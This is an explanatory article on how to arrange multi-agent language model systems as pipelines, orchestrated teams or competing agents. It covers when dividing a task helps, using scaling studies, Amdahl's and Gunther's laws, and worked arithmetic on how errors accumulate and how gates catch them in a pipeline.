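# Pipelines, layered teams and competing agents: how to arrange multi-agent language model systems, and why control weakens as agents multiply

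## What the three arrangements are and what control over them means

A multi-agent language model system is software in which several agents work on one job. An agent is a language model that runs in a loop: the model chooses an action, a tool carries it out (by searching the web, editing a file or running a test), and the system adds the result to the model's input before the next choice. *Building multi-agent systems*, a guide from Claude's developer Anthropic, defines the multi-agent case as several instances of a model with separate conversation contexts, coordinated through code. A context is the text a model receives as input when it chooses an action. The separate contexts matter most here because what one agent has read isn't available to the others until some part of the system passes it on.

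Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, write the loop out formally. At step t, agent i has a history h(i,t), which holds its task and every action and result so far. The language model acts as a decision function π that picks the next action from that history, α(i,t) = π(h(i,t)). The environment E returns an observation, o(i,t) = E(α(i,t)), and the system appends the action and observation to the history, which it truncates when it exceeds the model's input limit. Each agent has its own history, but all agents share one E. Agent 2 can therefore change a file that agent 1 read a minute ago, and agent 1's history won't include the change until agent 1 reads the file again.

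The topology of a system is the pattern of which agents pass information or instructions to which others. Researchers usually draw it as a directed graph. In *Topological Structure Learning Should Be A Research Priority for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) use an arrow from one agent to another to mean that the sender's output becomes part of the receiver's input. They name four common shapes and give a published system as an example of each: the chain (MetaGPT), the star (CAMEL), the tree (AutoGen) and the fully connected graph (GPTSwarm).

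In a handoff, one agent passes work and its context to another. Agents mostly do this in ordinary prose, so the receiving agent cannot rely on a particular format, as it could if handoffs were like messages between conventional programs. Shared state is everything that several agents can read and change, such as source files, database records, a task list or a plan.

### Fixed steps and steps chosen at run time

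Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows, in which predefined code paths connect the models and tools, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and tool use. In a workflow, a programmer has written steps such as "run the translator, check the length, then run the editor", and anyone who reads the code can list every possible order of steps before the system starts. In an agent, the model chooses the steps as it runs, so the full order is known only when the run ends. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they offer predictability and consistency, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict how many steps the work will take.

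Code and models can share control of a single system. Code may fix the order of four stages while an agent decides how many actions to take within one of them. Anthropic classifies its "orchestrator-workers" pattern as a workflow, although the orchestrator, a central model, chooses the subtasks after seeing the input. Code ensures that the work is divided and the results are combined, but a model decides the rest. A label for the whole system is therefore not very informative. A designer learns more by noting whether code or a model makes each decision, such as how to divide the task, what order to do the parts in, how many agents to start, and when to stop.

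### One software change under three arrangements

For example, a company that sells invoicing software might want to let its customers bill in several currencies. The work breaks into twenty subtasks. The first is to change the database layout so that every amount has a currency. Two more can start after that, one to convert the old records and one to write a shared module that adds, rounds and formats amounts of money. The next eight are to switch each of these parts of the product to the module: the invoice screen, the payment page, refunds, tax, reports, data export, emails, and the interface for outside programmers. Another eight are to write a set of tests for each part, and the last is to assemble and release the result.

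The longest chain of dependencies has five subtasks: the database, the money module, one part of the product, its tests and the release. The change therefore takes at least five steps in a row, however many agents the company uses.

In a pipeline, agents work in a fixed order, each on the output of the one before.

database → money module → old records → invoice screen → … → last set of tests → release

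With one agent per subtask, this pipeline has twenty stages, and its designer has to place every subtask after those it depends on. Agents could work on the eight parts of the product in parallel, but the pipeline handles them one at a time, so the change takes twenty steps when the dependencies require only five. In exchange, the designer can put a gate between any two stages, which is a check that can reject work and send it back. For instance, a short program could give the money module a hundred sums and compare the rounding with known answers. A company might also divide the pipeline by kind of work, with one agent that writes code, one that tests it and one that reviews it, and send each subtask through all three.

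In a layered system, agents at one level plan, assign or check the work of agents at another.

orchestrator → workers 1, 2, 3 … → orchestrator → finished change

The orchestrator reads the request, works out the twenty subtasks, and hands the database change to a worker. When the result comes back, the orchestrator starts two workers, then eight. *Claude Code Swarms* explains that in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, such workers (subagents) report only to the agent that started them and cannot talk to each other. If the refunds worker discovers that the payment processor rejects some currencies, the payment page worker learns this only if the orchestrator recognises that it matters for the payment page and passes it on.

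A worker may run workers of its own, which adds another level. According to Anthropic's *Building Effective AI Agents*, the agent at the top then deals only with the leader of that team and does not see any further delegation. A layer may also only check work. In the simplest version, which Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) calls generator-verifier, one agent produces a draft and another accepts it or returns it with objections, until the draft passes or the loop reaches its limit.

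Competing agents run at the same time in no fixed order and can displace one another's work, though their goals need not conflict. The term covers two situations that call for different remedies. In one of them, rival agents attempt the same task, and the system then chooses one result or merges several.

money module → agents A, B and C → tests → one module kept

In the competing arrangement, three agents write the money module independently, a test suite scores the three versions, and the company discards two of them, as planned. It can also give each agent a private copy of the code so that they cannot interfere with each other's work.

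Contention arises between agents with different tasks that need to change the same file, record or resource at once.

refunds agent → payment processor file ← payment page agent

Suppose the company puts the twenty subtasks on a shared list and lets eight agents claim whatever is ready. Claude Code's agent teams have a list like this, which releases a task once the tasks it depends on are complete. When the money module is ready, eight agents start on eight parts of the product. Two of them edit the file that connects to the payment processor, and the one that saves last may erase what the other wrote. Faults between simultaneous agents are a separate subject because nobody plans them and quite possibly nobody notices them. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes a real system of this kind, in which sixteen agents worked on one codebase without active human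 intervention.

Anthropic's terms for parallel work follow the same division. "Voting" runs one task several times, which produces rivals. "Sectioning" splits a task into parts meant to be independent, and contention arises if they are less independent than the designer assumed.

Systems in use tend to mix the arrangements. The currency change might go through a pipeline of build, test and release, with an orchestrator managing the build and three agents competing on the money module because so much depends on it. To search for vulnerabilities in open-source software, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt and a shared forum, asked them to review one another's findings, and left the final decision to a separate arbiter agent. This adds a supervising layer above agents that compete in the search while communicating as peers.

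The mixture can also change during a run. *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a team of 1,000 agents that wrote out a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. One agent led and 999 helped, but Anthropic did not prescribe how they should coordinate, so the team's final arrangement could not have been known in advance. The lead agent spent the first ten minutes creating five tables in a shared database, for assignments, plans, notes, subtasks and finished work. It then assigned the statements to groups of sixteen or seventeen, which made the system layered. Later the helpers began to create subtasks themselves and claim them without waiting for the lead, which comes closer to agents working from a common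 list. Each helper had its own branch (a separate line of changes to the project) and merged finished work into a common one. There was also a gate, because a result counted only after Lean had accepted it.

### Counting the channels

A channel here is a pair of agents that can pass something directly to each other. A pipeline of n agents has n − 1 channels, and an orchestrator with n workers has n. If every agent can talk directly to every other, each of the n agents has n − 1 partners. Adding up the partners counts every pair twice, so the total is n(n − 1)/2 channels.

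| Arrangement | Channels | n = 10 | n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline of n agents | n − 1 | 9 | 99 |
| Orchestrator with n workers | n | 10 | 100 |
| n agents, all talking to all | n(n − 1)/2 | 45 | 4,950 |

Going from 10 agents to 100 multiplies the number of communication channels by roughly ten in a pipeline or under an orchestrator, and by 110 if every agent talks to every other agent.

The totals are only a rough guide to difficulty. An orchestrator with a hundred channels has to hold whatever comes back through them in its own context. Anthropic warns that when information is handed off this way several times, critical details often disappear in the summaries. In a pipeline of a hundred agents, a fact known only to the first agent reaches the last only if all 99 handoffs preserve it.

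Competing agents can fall anywhere in the table or outside it. If they never message each other, they need one channel each, to whatever collects their answers. Kim and colleagues call this design independent. Competing agents that exchange no messages can still affect each other through shared files. Eight agents working in one codebase form 28 pairs, any of which could conflict, and a diagram of messages would show none of these pairs.

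Two systems with the same topology can also differ in who has authority over decisions. In one, a single agent may be able to overrule the rest, while in the other all the agents may vote. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) lists the topology, meaning the graph of permitted messages, as one of seven things a designer has to specify. The others are the agents and the form of their inputs and outputs, who has authority over each decision, the timing, the rule for combining results, the conditions for stopping, and what happens when an agent fails or keeps disagreeing.

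### Control in four parts

Control over such a system means being able to predict what it will do, limit how far its errors spread, find their cause, and stop the system. An engineer can check each of these separately, and a system may do well on one and badly on another.

To test how predictable a system is, the engineer lists the expected steps, their order and their cost before a run, then compares the list with the trace, the record of every message, tool call and result. Pipelines are the most predictable of the three arrangements. Anthropic notes that the operator of a sequential workflow can map the entire process and estimate its cost in advance, while in systems of peers small changes can alter the agents' behaviour unpredictably. Even in a pipeline, though, the engineer can mainly predict the order of the stages, because each agent's output is sampled from a probability distribution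 and the same stage may write different code on another run.

To measure how errors spread, one can plant a fault and count how many subtasks it reaches before something rejects it. A rounding fault in the money module can affect seventeen later subtasks: eight parts of the product, eight sets of tests and the release. A fault in the email subtask can affect two. These numbers come from the dependencies among the subtasks, so they are the same however the company arranges its agents. The arrangement determines what might stop the fault or make it worse. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov expect pipelines to carry early errors downstream and an orchestrator's mistake to pass into every subtask it delegates. They expect discussion among peers to reinforce a misconception the agents already share. They offer these as predictions to test, and the structure alone makes them plausible.

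To find the cause of an error, the engineer works back from the result. If the total on a customer's invoice is wrong, the engineer needs to identify which agent introduced the error, at which step, and from what input. This requires a record of which agent produced each output and who delegated the work to it, which Nechepurenko and Shuvalov call decision provenance. In a pipeline, the engineer checks the stages in reverse order until the total is right. In a layered system, the engineer must also check the instructions, because a worker may have faithfully carried out a bad one. With competing agents, the record must also preserve the order in which their steps interleaved, since the same edits in a different order can produce a different file. The amount to read grows with the number of channels, so it can eventually exceed what one person can read.

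Stopping and undoing need separate tests. To test stopping, an engineer halts a run halfway through and measures how long it takes for every agent to stop. A pipeline stops when the code does not start the next stage. In a layered system, halting the orchestrator may not stop the workers it has already started. Agents that respond to each other's notes in a shared store may never finish, so Anthropic advises designers to set an explicit end condition, such as a time budget, a set number of rounds without new findings, or one agent assigned to declare the work complete.

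How easily the company can undo the agents' work depends less on the arrangement than on what the agents have done. Version control, which keeps every earlier version of the source files, can reverse all the edits to the invoicing code in minutes. Converting the old records overwrites data that customers rely on, so the company has to copy that data before the agent starts. If the email agent has sent test emails to real customers, the company can't take them back.

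## Deciding whether to divide a task, and among how many agents

The company could also give all twenty subtasks to one agent. That agent needs no handoffs, and what it learned while writing the money module is still in its context when it reaches the refunds, unless the context has filled up by then. A team gives up this advantage, so it has to gain something larger in return. The sensible first step is to run a single agent on the task, or on a few similar ones, and record how often it succeeds, how long it takes and how many tokens it uses. (A token is the unit in which models read and write text, roughly three quarters of an English word.)

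A team might get a better result than the single agent, or the same result sooner. If the company has promised the feature by Friday, it may pay for five agents to finish what one would finish the following Wednesday. If the single agent keeps getting the tax calculations wrong, finishing sooner doesn't help, and the company needs to know whether a team would get them right.

A fair comparison also gives the single agent as much computation as the team. If five agents each use as many tokens as the single agent, the team should be compared with one agent that has five times the token budget, or with the best of five separate attempts. A team that beats one ordinary attempt may do so only because it used more computation.

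### Teams and single agents on the same budget

Kim and colleagues gave every architecture the same prompts, tools and token budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens per attempt. They tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The strongest were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the results describe models of 2025. The latest version of the study covers six benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) and 260 configurations, each of which is one model in one architecture on one benchmark.

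One of the five architectures was a single agent. In the independent design, three agents worked on the task without communicating, and a program joined their answers without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed three workers for up to five rounds. In the decentralised design, three agents debated for three rounds. The hybrid design had an orchestrator and let the workers exchange some messages with each other.

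The table gives the single agent's average success rate on each benchmark and the relative change under the best and worst team designs. On the financial questions, for instance, +80.8% means success rose from 34.9% to 63.1%.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Questions for a junior financial analyst | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
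| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across many websites | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Workbench | Office work such as email and calendars | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Terminal-Bench | Jobs on a computer's command line | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
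| PlanCraft | Crafting objects in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The average change across all the teams and benchmarks was −0.3%. A designer who chose a team without considering the task would therefore have gained nothing on average, and could have done much better or worse.

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between finance and crafting with traces from each. The single agent made a diorite wall in Minecraft in three turns, by looking up the recipe, moving the diorite onto the crafting grid and crafting the wall. The centralised team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to another and the crafting to a third. Looking up a recipe takes a single step, and all the agents could already see the inventory, so only the crafting agent contributed anything, while the others used up tokens on messages.

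On a financial question about a merger, the single agent searched the news, then the company's filings, and spent the next five turns going from source to source without covering enough of them. The team divided the work among three agents that didn't have to wait for one another: one read news and regulation, another read the filings, and a third studied the effect on the company's operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings.

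Kim and colleagues rated the complexity of each benchmark from 0 to 1, and gave finance 0.41 and crafting 0.42, so difficulty doesn't account for the contrast. The two tasks differ in whether one step changes the conditions for the next. Each move in Minecraft alters the inventory that later moves depend on, whereas reading one company filing leaves the others as they were.

The currency change includes both kinds of work. The money module has to wait for the database change, so splitting those two subtasks among several agents would mostly create messages, as it did in Minecraft. The eight parts of the product are more like the financial sources.

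### The 45% threshold

The advice most often drawn from the study is to avoid a team when a single agent already succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The Decoder, a technology news site, presented this as a rule of thumb when it covered an earlier version with 180 configurations. The figure comes from an equation that Kim and colleagues fitted to their results. The two terms that produce the threshold are

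0.040 × log(1 + n) − 0.236 × P × log(1 + n)

Here n is the number of agents and P is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. Factoring log(1 + n) out of both terms leaves 0.040 − 0.236P. Extra agents help when this is positive and hurt when it is negative, so the threshold is P = 0.040/0.236, or 0.17 standard deviations above the average, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%.

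The individual results on SWE-bench Verified roughly fit this pattern. GPT-5 nano, a small model, fixed one of twenty faults alone and seven under an orchestrator, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from fourteen to ten. Across SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, Kim and colleagues found that the threshold matched the outcome in 94% of sixteen combinations of model and benchmark.

Twenty tasks is a small sample, though, so the margin of error on each of these scores is about 20 percentage points either way. Even if teams make no difference, a model that was lucky when it worked alone will tend to look worse in a team, and an unlucky one will tend to look better. Luck probably can't explain why GPT-5 nano improved under all four team designs, but it could explain many of the smaller changes.

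The coefficients are also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for 0.040 runs from −0.074 to 0.155. Dividing those limits by 0.236 puts the threshold anywhere from 0.31 standard deviations below the average to 0.66 above it, even if 0.236 is exactly right. The 0.236 coefficient passes an ordinary significance test (p = 0.004), but it fails when Kim and colleagues allow for having only six benchmarks (p = 0.105) or for testing nineteen coefficients at once (p = 0.084).

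Only one of the nineteen coefficients passes both corrections, the one for the single agent's success rate alone. Kim and colleagues take it as confirmation that teams stop helping once a single agent is good enough. But this coefficient is positive and doesn't involve the number of agents, so it shows only that systems in general score higher on tasks that one agent already does well.

The full equation explains 37.3% of the variation in results that Kim and colleagues held back when fitting it (a cross-validated R² of 0.373). A far simpler version, based on the model's general ability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36.0%. The full equation picked the best architecture for 87% of the held-back configurations, but it did worse on three later models that Kim and colleagues tested on BrowseComp-Plus (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Flash). For each one, it wrongly predicted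 that the hybrid design would be best.

Those three models still give some support to the general idea. GPT-5.2 succeeded 45% of the time alone, and its best team improved on that by 6.7%. The two Gemini models started lower, at 36% and 34%, and gained about 40%. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 (a developer's report on how it tested a model) gives 83.73% for the best single agent on the web-search benchmark BrowseComp and 86.57% for a multi-agent system. The team therefore scored higher even though the single agent was already far above 45%, but the gain is small and extra computation might explain it if the team used more tokens. It seems best to expect less benefit from a team as the single agent improves, without treating 45% as the point where the benefit ends.

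### Why small budgets favour one agent

Teams also take more turns, where a turn is one round of reasoning and response. Kim and colleagues fitted the total number of turns T to the number of agents n:

T = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

Because the exponent is greater than 1, the number of turns grows faster than the number of agents. The formula gives about 24 turns for three agents, 69 for six and 157 for ten, while the single agent in the study averaged 7.2.

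If the whole team shares 4,800 tokens, each turn gets shorter as the number of turns grows. The single agent had about 670 tokens per turn, while the hybrid team, which took 44.3 turns, had about 108. Ten agents taking 157 turns would have 31 tokens per turn, enough for a sentence or two. This is why Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning becomes too thin beyond three or four agents. With a budget a thousand times larger, ten agents could take the same number of turns and still have ample tokens for reasoning in each.

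The formula needs care because Kim and colleagues fitted it to averages for whole architectures with one to four agents, and ten is well outside that range. The architectures also differ in how much their agents talk. Three independent agents took 11.4 turns, while three debating agents took 26.1. In a separate test with up to nine agents, Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, and Gemini 2.5 Pro under an orchestrator gained little beyond five.

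It is also unclear how closely the token budgets matched. The single agent and the centralised team succeeded almost equally often (46.6% and 46.3%), yet the study gives the single agent a score of 67.7 for success per thousand tokens and the team only 21.5. If both had used the same number of tokens, these scores would be nearly equal too. The teams may have used more tokens, which would make their average result worse than it looks.

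None of the five architectures was a fixed pipeline. Kim and colleagues showed that teams do badly on crafting when agents divide it among themselves and confer, but they didn't test agents that take turns in a set order, each continuing from the last. *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026) describes a closer test, in which a planner passed its work to an executor and then to a third role. With the same total number of model calls, the team scored 0.015 higher than the single agent, which could easily be chance (p = 0.80). When the team had two to three times as much computation, it tied with the single agent at 0.739. *Worse Together* (2026) likewise cites evidence that one agent often matches a team of copies of the same model.

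### How much time extra agents can save

A team that only matches a single agent's result may still finish sooner. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl described a limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program, and the same arithmetic applies to agents.

Suppose one agent needs one unit of time for the whole task, and p is the share of the work that agents can do in parallel. The remaining share, 1 − p, takes as long as before, however many agents there are. N agents divide the parallel share equally and finish it in p/N. The new total is (1 − p) + p/N, and dividing the old time by the new one gives the speedup:

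S(N) = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

With five agents and 90% parallel work, this is 1/(0.1 + 0.18), or 3.57.

| Parallel share of the work | 5 agents | 100 agents | No limit on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.57 times faster | 9.17 | 10 |
| 50% | 1.67 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 20% | 1.19 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

When half of the work is parallel, five agents achieve most of the possible speedup, and another 95 add very little. A designer would save more time by making the other half parallel.

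Amdahl's law also assumes that agents can split the parallel work as finely as they like, but real subtasks are harder to split. If each of the twenty subtasks in the currency change takes an hour, one agent needs twenty hours, two need eleven, four need seven and eight need five. Five agents take as long as four, because sixteen subtasks remain between the money module and the release, and either four or five agents need four rounds to finish them. A ninth agent saves no time, because the longest chain of dependencies takes five hours.

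These times leave out the cost of working together. The universal scalability law, which the performance analyst Neil Gunther developed for computer systems, adds it:

S(N) = N / (1 + α(N − 1) + βN(N − 1))

The term with α covers waiting for something that only one agent can use at a time, such as the only copy of a test database. If β is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with α equal to the share of the work that can't be done in parallel. The term with β covers the effort of keeping agents consistent with each other. It grows with N(N − 1), which is twice the number of pairs of agents, so it is small in a small team but eventually outweighs the other terms as the team grows.

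The speedup is greatest when N is √((1 − α)/β). With α = 0.05 and β = 0.01, that is √95, or just under ten agents. Ten agents work 4.3 times as fast as one, twenty work 3.5 times as fast, and a hundred are slightly slower than one. Even reducing β to a tenth only moves the peak from about ten agents to about thirty-one. These values are illustrative, and a designer has to estimate α and β by timing real runs with different numbers of agents.

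Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, uses a simpler formula from economics, in which N agents work N^λ times as fast as one. If λ is 1, the agents never get in each other's way. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that Ord puts λ between 0.5 and 0.7 for teams of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, close to what economists have found for human teams. In that range, a hundred agents work between ten and about twenty-five times as fast as one. At 0.6, they work about sixteen times as fast, so they use about six times as many agent-hours as one agent would on the same job.

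The two formulas give opposite results for large teams. Going from ten agents to a hundred makes the team four times as fast with λ at 0.6, but cuts its speed to less than a quarter in the illustration of Gunther's law. Which fits better presumably depends on how much the agents need to keep checking with each other, so a designer shouldn't assume that a trend up to ten agents will continue to a hundred.

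### What newer models do with more agents and more time

Developers have changed how they train models since 2025. Noam Brown, who researches multi-agent systems at OpenAI, has said that earlier reasoning models had learned to reason alone and that messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. According to Understanding AI, OpenAI now trains some models alongside other agents and gives them tools to message each other. The models that Kim and colleagues tested may therefore have been unusually bad at working with other agents. Newer models also tend to work for hours instead of a few thousand tokens.

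Understanding AI also describes the multi-agent results in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5. Going from one agent to ten brought the largest improvement, and adding more agents beyond that helped much less. A team of a hundred was far ahead of teams of ten and thirty after two hours, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time, so the extra agents mainly made the work faster, at least on those tasks.

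*Avalon-M1* (2026) makes a similar comparison on EdgeBench, a set of open-ended research and engineering problems that run for up to twelve hours. In each of its 784 runs, either a single agent or an organisation led by a "CEO" agent worked on one of 49 tasks. The single agent was ahead for roughly the first 24 minutes. The best organisation then overtook it, but the differences were small by the end. These results give little reason to prefer an organisation for a half-hour run.

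More agents don't always save time either. In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), teams scored higher than a single agent on the programming benchmark ProgramBench but cost more and took 1.4 to 3.8 times as long. The extra time was greatest when the lead agent was idle until its workers finished.

Some evidence also suggests that teams reach results that single agents don't. In a paper of 17 September 2026, scientists at Microsoft Research and UC Berkeley compared teams with individual agents that had plenty of time and resources. Understanding AI reports that the teams still scored higher on certain benchmarks, and that a team completed one task on which the individual agents failed entirely. Teams helped most on long tasks where agents could check their progress. Understanding AI considers it an open question whether this holds beyond a few examples.

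*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) compares ten copies of the model Qwen3.8-27B working as one team with ten working separately, with twelve hours each. The team scored higher than the best of the separate agents on 8 of 12 tasks. On the task KDA Chunk Forward, an average team of ten scored 13.1, while the best of a hundred separate agents scored 11.8. The hundred agents had ten times as many agent-hours as the team, so computation alone can't explain the gap. On a task to write a mathematical proof in Lean, the best of a hundred separate agents scored 19.0 out of 100, and the best of five teams scored 45.8.

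The best team size varied from task to task, so a designer who tested only one task would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the others. On Graph Node Classification, a hundred agents split into twenty teams of five did no better than separate agents, but when they were split into two teams of fifty, both teams got a perfect score. On Dabic Gravity Inversion, scores hardly changed across most team sizes but dropped to 27.5 for a single team of a hundred.

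The benefit of letting agents choose their work can also be mistaken for a benefit of coordination. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares the 45 agents that searched for software vulnerabilities through a shared forum with agents that worked separately on assigned sections of code. Using Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating agents found 266 vulnerabilities in 27 million tokens, and the separate agents found 21 in 6.5 million, so the coordinating agents found about three times as many per token. But the separate agents had been told to search the core directories, and roughly half of the 266 were outside them. Within those directories, the two methods found similar numbers per token. Only twelve vulnerabilities turned up in both searches, so a company that wants to find as many as possible might reasonably run both.

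The largest example is the least informative about team size. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion, in a few days. Brown later said he had no evidence that it took 10,000 agents, and that 1,000 might have done nearly as well. OpenAI hadn't tested this because runs of that size are so expensive. He gave most of the credit to the unreleased model and said he "wouldn't even attribute 10% of the credit to multi-agent". With λ at 0.6, 10,000 agents would work about four times as fast as 1,000, which might mean days instead of weeks. That is only a guess about speed, and without a smaller run for comparison, nobody can say whether the number of agents affected the result.

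### Choosing a number for the currency change

The company can start by having one agent attempt the whole change, or a smaller version with two parts of the product instead of eight. If the result is good and arrives in time, the company doesn't need a team. If the agent makes mistakes, the trace may show whether more agents could help. An agent that lost track of earlier decisions because its context filled up might do better with less to handle. But if it misunderstood how refunds work, a team will probably make the same mistake, since every agent runs the same model.

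If the problem is time, one agent should still do the database and the money module, because dividing them gains nothing. Four agents can then share the remaining work and finish in about seven hours. Eight agents would finish in five, but the number of pairs that could conflict rises from 6 to 28. The company can time the four agents before deciding whether to add four more. If they take nine hours instead of seven, working together has already added two hours, as much as the extra agents were expected to save.

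## Building a sequential pipeline

A pipeline suits work in which each step needs the result of the step before, such as taking one part of the product from a request to finished code. For refunds, the company could use four stages. One agent would write a specification (a precise list of what the code must do), a second would change the code, a third would write tests and a fourth would review the result. A designer can use more or fewer stages, depending on how much one agent can handle.

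The designer sets the order of the stages by writing down what each one needs and which stage produces it. Each stage then needs a specification of its inputs and required outputs, precise enough for a program to detect when something is missing. In CIO's *True multi-agent collaboration doesn’t work* (2026), Shivanath Devinarayanan of Asymbl, which runs more than 150 agents, says his team does this for every handoff. Before two agents interact, the team maps the data that passes between them, its format, the conditions for passing it, and what triggers human review.

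For refunds, the plan might look like this:

| Stage | Receives | Must deliver | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | The request and the present refunds code | A list of rules, each with a worked example | An accountant compares the examples with real refunds |
| Code | The request, the specification and the money module | Changed code | The code builds and the old tests still pass |
| Tests | The request, the specification and the names of the functions to test | At least one test for every rule | A program counts the tests and runs them |
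| Review | Everything above | Approval, or a list of faults with an example of each | A program reproduces each fault before the code goes back |

The tester doesn't see the new code, so if the coder has misread a rule, the tester is less likely to copy the mistake.

It helps to choose the criteria for each gate before the work starts. *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026) describes a system with a planner, an executor and a critic, in which the acceptance criteria are set in advance. The critic can veto the work, and the agent that wrote the code can't declare it complete. Some criteria, such as whether the code is easy to read, need a model or a person to judge them. *What I Learned Building a Correctness-Gated Multi-Agent Workflow for Research* (2026) describes a workflow in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini review every change independently, and the agent that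 wrote it makes corrections until they approve. Three companies developed these tools, so they may be less likely to share a blind spot than three copies of one model. For mathematical proofs, the workflow relies on Lean, a proof checker whose result doesn't depend on a model's judgment.

When a gate rejects work, it needs to return the reason to the agent, which will otherwise try again from the same input. The designer also has to decide which stage gets the work back. *SOEN-101* (2024) sends test results to the agent that wrote the code. *Evaluating Software Process Models for Multi-Agent Class-Level Code Generation* (2025) also lets the developer and tester send feedback to the design stage, but only to resolve an inconsistency or ambiguity. Each of these loops needs a cap on retries. When a stage reaches its cap, the pipeline should stop and hand the work to a person, because passing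 on the last attempt would let rejected work through the gate.

### MetaGPT and ChatDev

Two early pipelines took their stages from the job titles of a software company. One of them, *MetaGPT* (2023), gave its agents standard operating procedures, the written routines that companies use for recurring work. *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* (2026) describes the five roles in MetaGPT's original code. A product manager turns the request into requirements, user stories and an analysis of competing products. An architect uses the requirements to design the file structure and interfaces, and a project manager turns the design into a task list. An engineer writes the files one at a time. A quality engineer then writes tests, runs them and debugs the code, for at most five rounds.

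MetaGPT's agents publish their work to a shared message system instead of addressing each other directly. Each role acts only when a type of message it watches for arrives, so the architect can't start until the requirements exist. According to the survey *Towards Semantic-based Agent Communication Networks* (2026), the messages follow fixed schemas instead of free prose, and MetaGPT produced substantially fewer invented or incoherent statements than teams without such constraints. Its test loop comes only at the end, so a mistake in the requirements can pass through the design, the task list and the code before any test runs.

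*ChatDev* (2023) followed the waterfall model, in which each phase of a software project finishes before the next begins. It split design, coding and testing into small subtasks and had two agents discuss each one, with one proposing solutions and the other checking them. An agent could ask for missing details before it answered, which MetaGPT's one-way documents didn't allow. According to *Think-on-Process* (2024), this chain of conversations also lets users see every task in detail.

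Researchers soon began to move away from a fixed process. *Think-on-Process* proposed generating a new process for each project. By 2026, *Improving the Efficiency of Language Agent Teams with Adaptive Task Graphs* was using the 2023 version of MetaGPT as a baseline to compare a fixed procedure with newer designs. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) suggests a reason for the change. The software around a model is built on assumptions about what the model can't do alone, and these go out of date as models improve. For example, a model that can plan its own files doesn't need a project manager agent to list them.

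The fixed handoffs seem to have remained more useful than the job titles. Diptamay Sanyal, an engineer at the security company CrowdStrike, told CIO that collaboration between agents often fails, but that chains of narrow modules with fixed handoffs and human checkpoints can work. Anthropic likewise finds that agents work together efficiently when each has defined inputs and outputs. Sanyal's account is one engineer's experience, though, and doesn't include a success rate.

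### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each stage does its work correctly with probability p, provided its input is correct, and that one faulty stage ruins the result. The pipeline then succeeds only if all n stages do. If the stages fail independently of one another, their probabilities multiply:

P(success) = p × p × … × p = p^n

With p = 0.95, five stages succeed 77% of the time and ten stages 60%. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has compared this effect to compound interest, and said that a 1% error at each step makes the result effectively random after a few thousand steps (Fortune, 2025). Under the formula, the chance of success is already down to about 0.00004 after 1,000 steps (0.99^1000).

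A gate improves these odds. Let d be the share of failures it catches, and allow one retry. The stage can succeed at the first attempt, with probability p. It can also fail (1 − p), have the failure caught (d) and succeed on the retry (p). Adding the two gives

P(stage succeeds) = p + (1 − p) × d × p

With p = 0.95 and d = 0.8, this is 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95, or 0.988.

| Stages | No gates | A gate and one retry at every stage |
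|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.79 |

Further retries add little because the gate missed most of the remaining failures. Even with unlimited retries, ten stages reach only 0.90. A gate that catches 95% of failures brings ten stages to 0.95 with a single retry, so a designer gains more by improving the gate than by raising the retry cap.

The formula for the gate assumes that a retry is as likely to succeed as a first attempt. An agent that failed because it misunderstood the payment processor may well misunderstand it again. If only half of the retries succeed, the probability that a ten-stage pipeline succeeds drops from 0.89 to 0.74.

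It also assumes that the gate never rejects good work. Suppose the gate wrongly rejects one good result in ten, and the pipeline stops after a second rejection at any stage. A ten-stage pipeline then succeeds 74% of the time. If the gate wrongly rejects one in five, the pipeline succeeds only 51% of the time, which is worse than having no gates.

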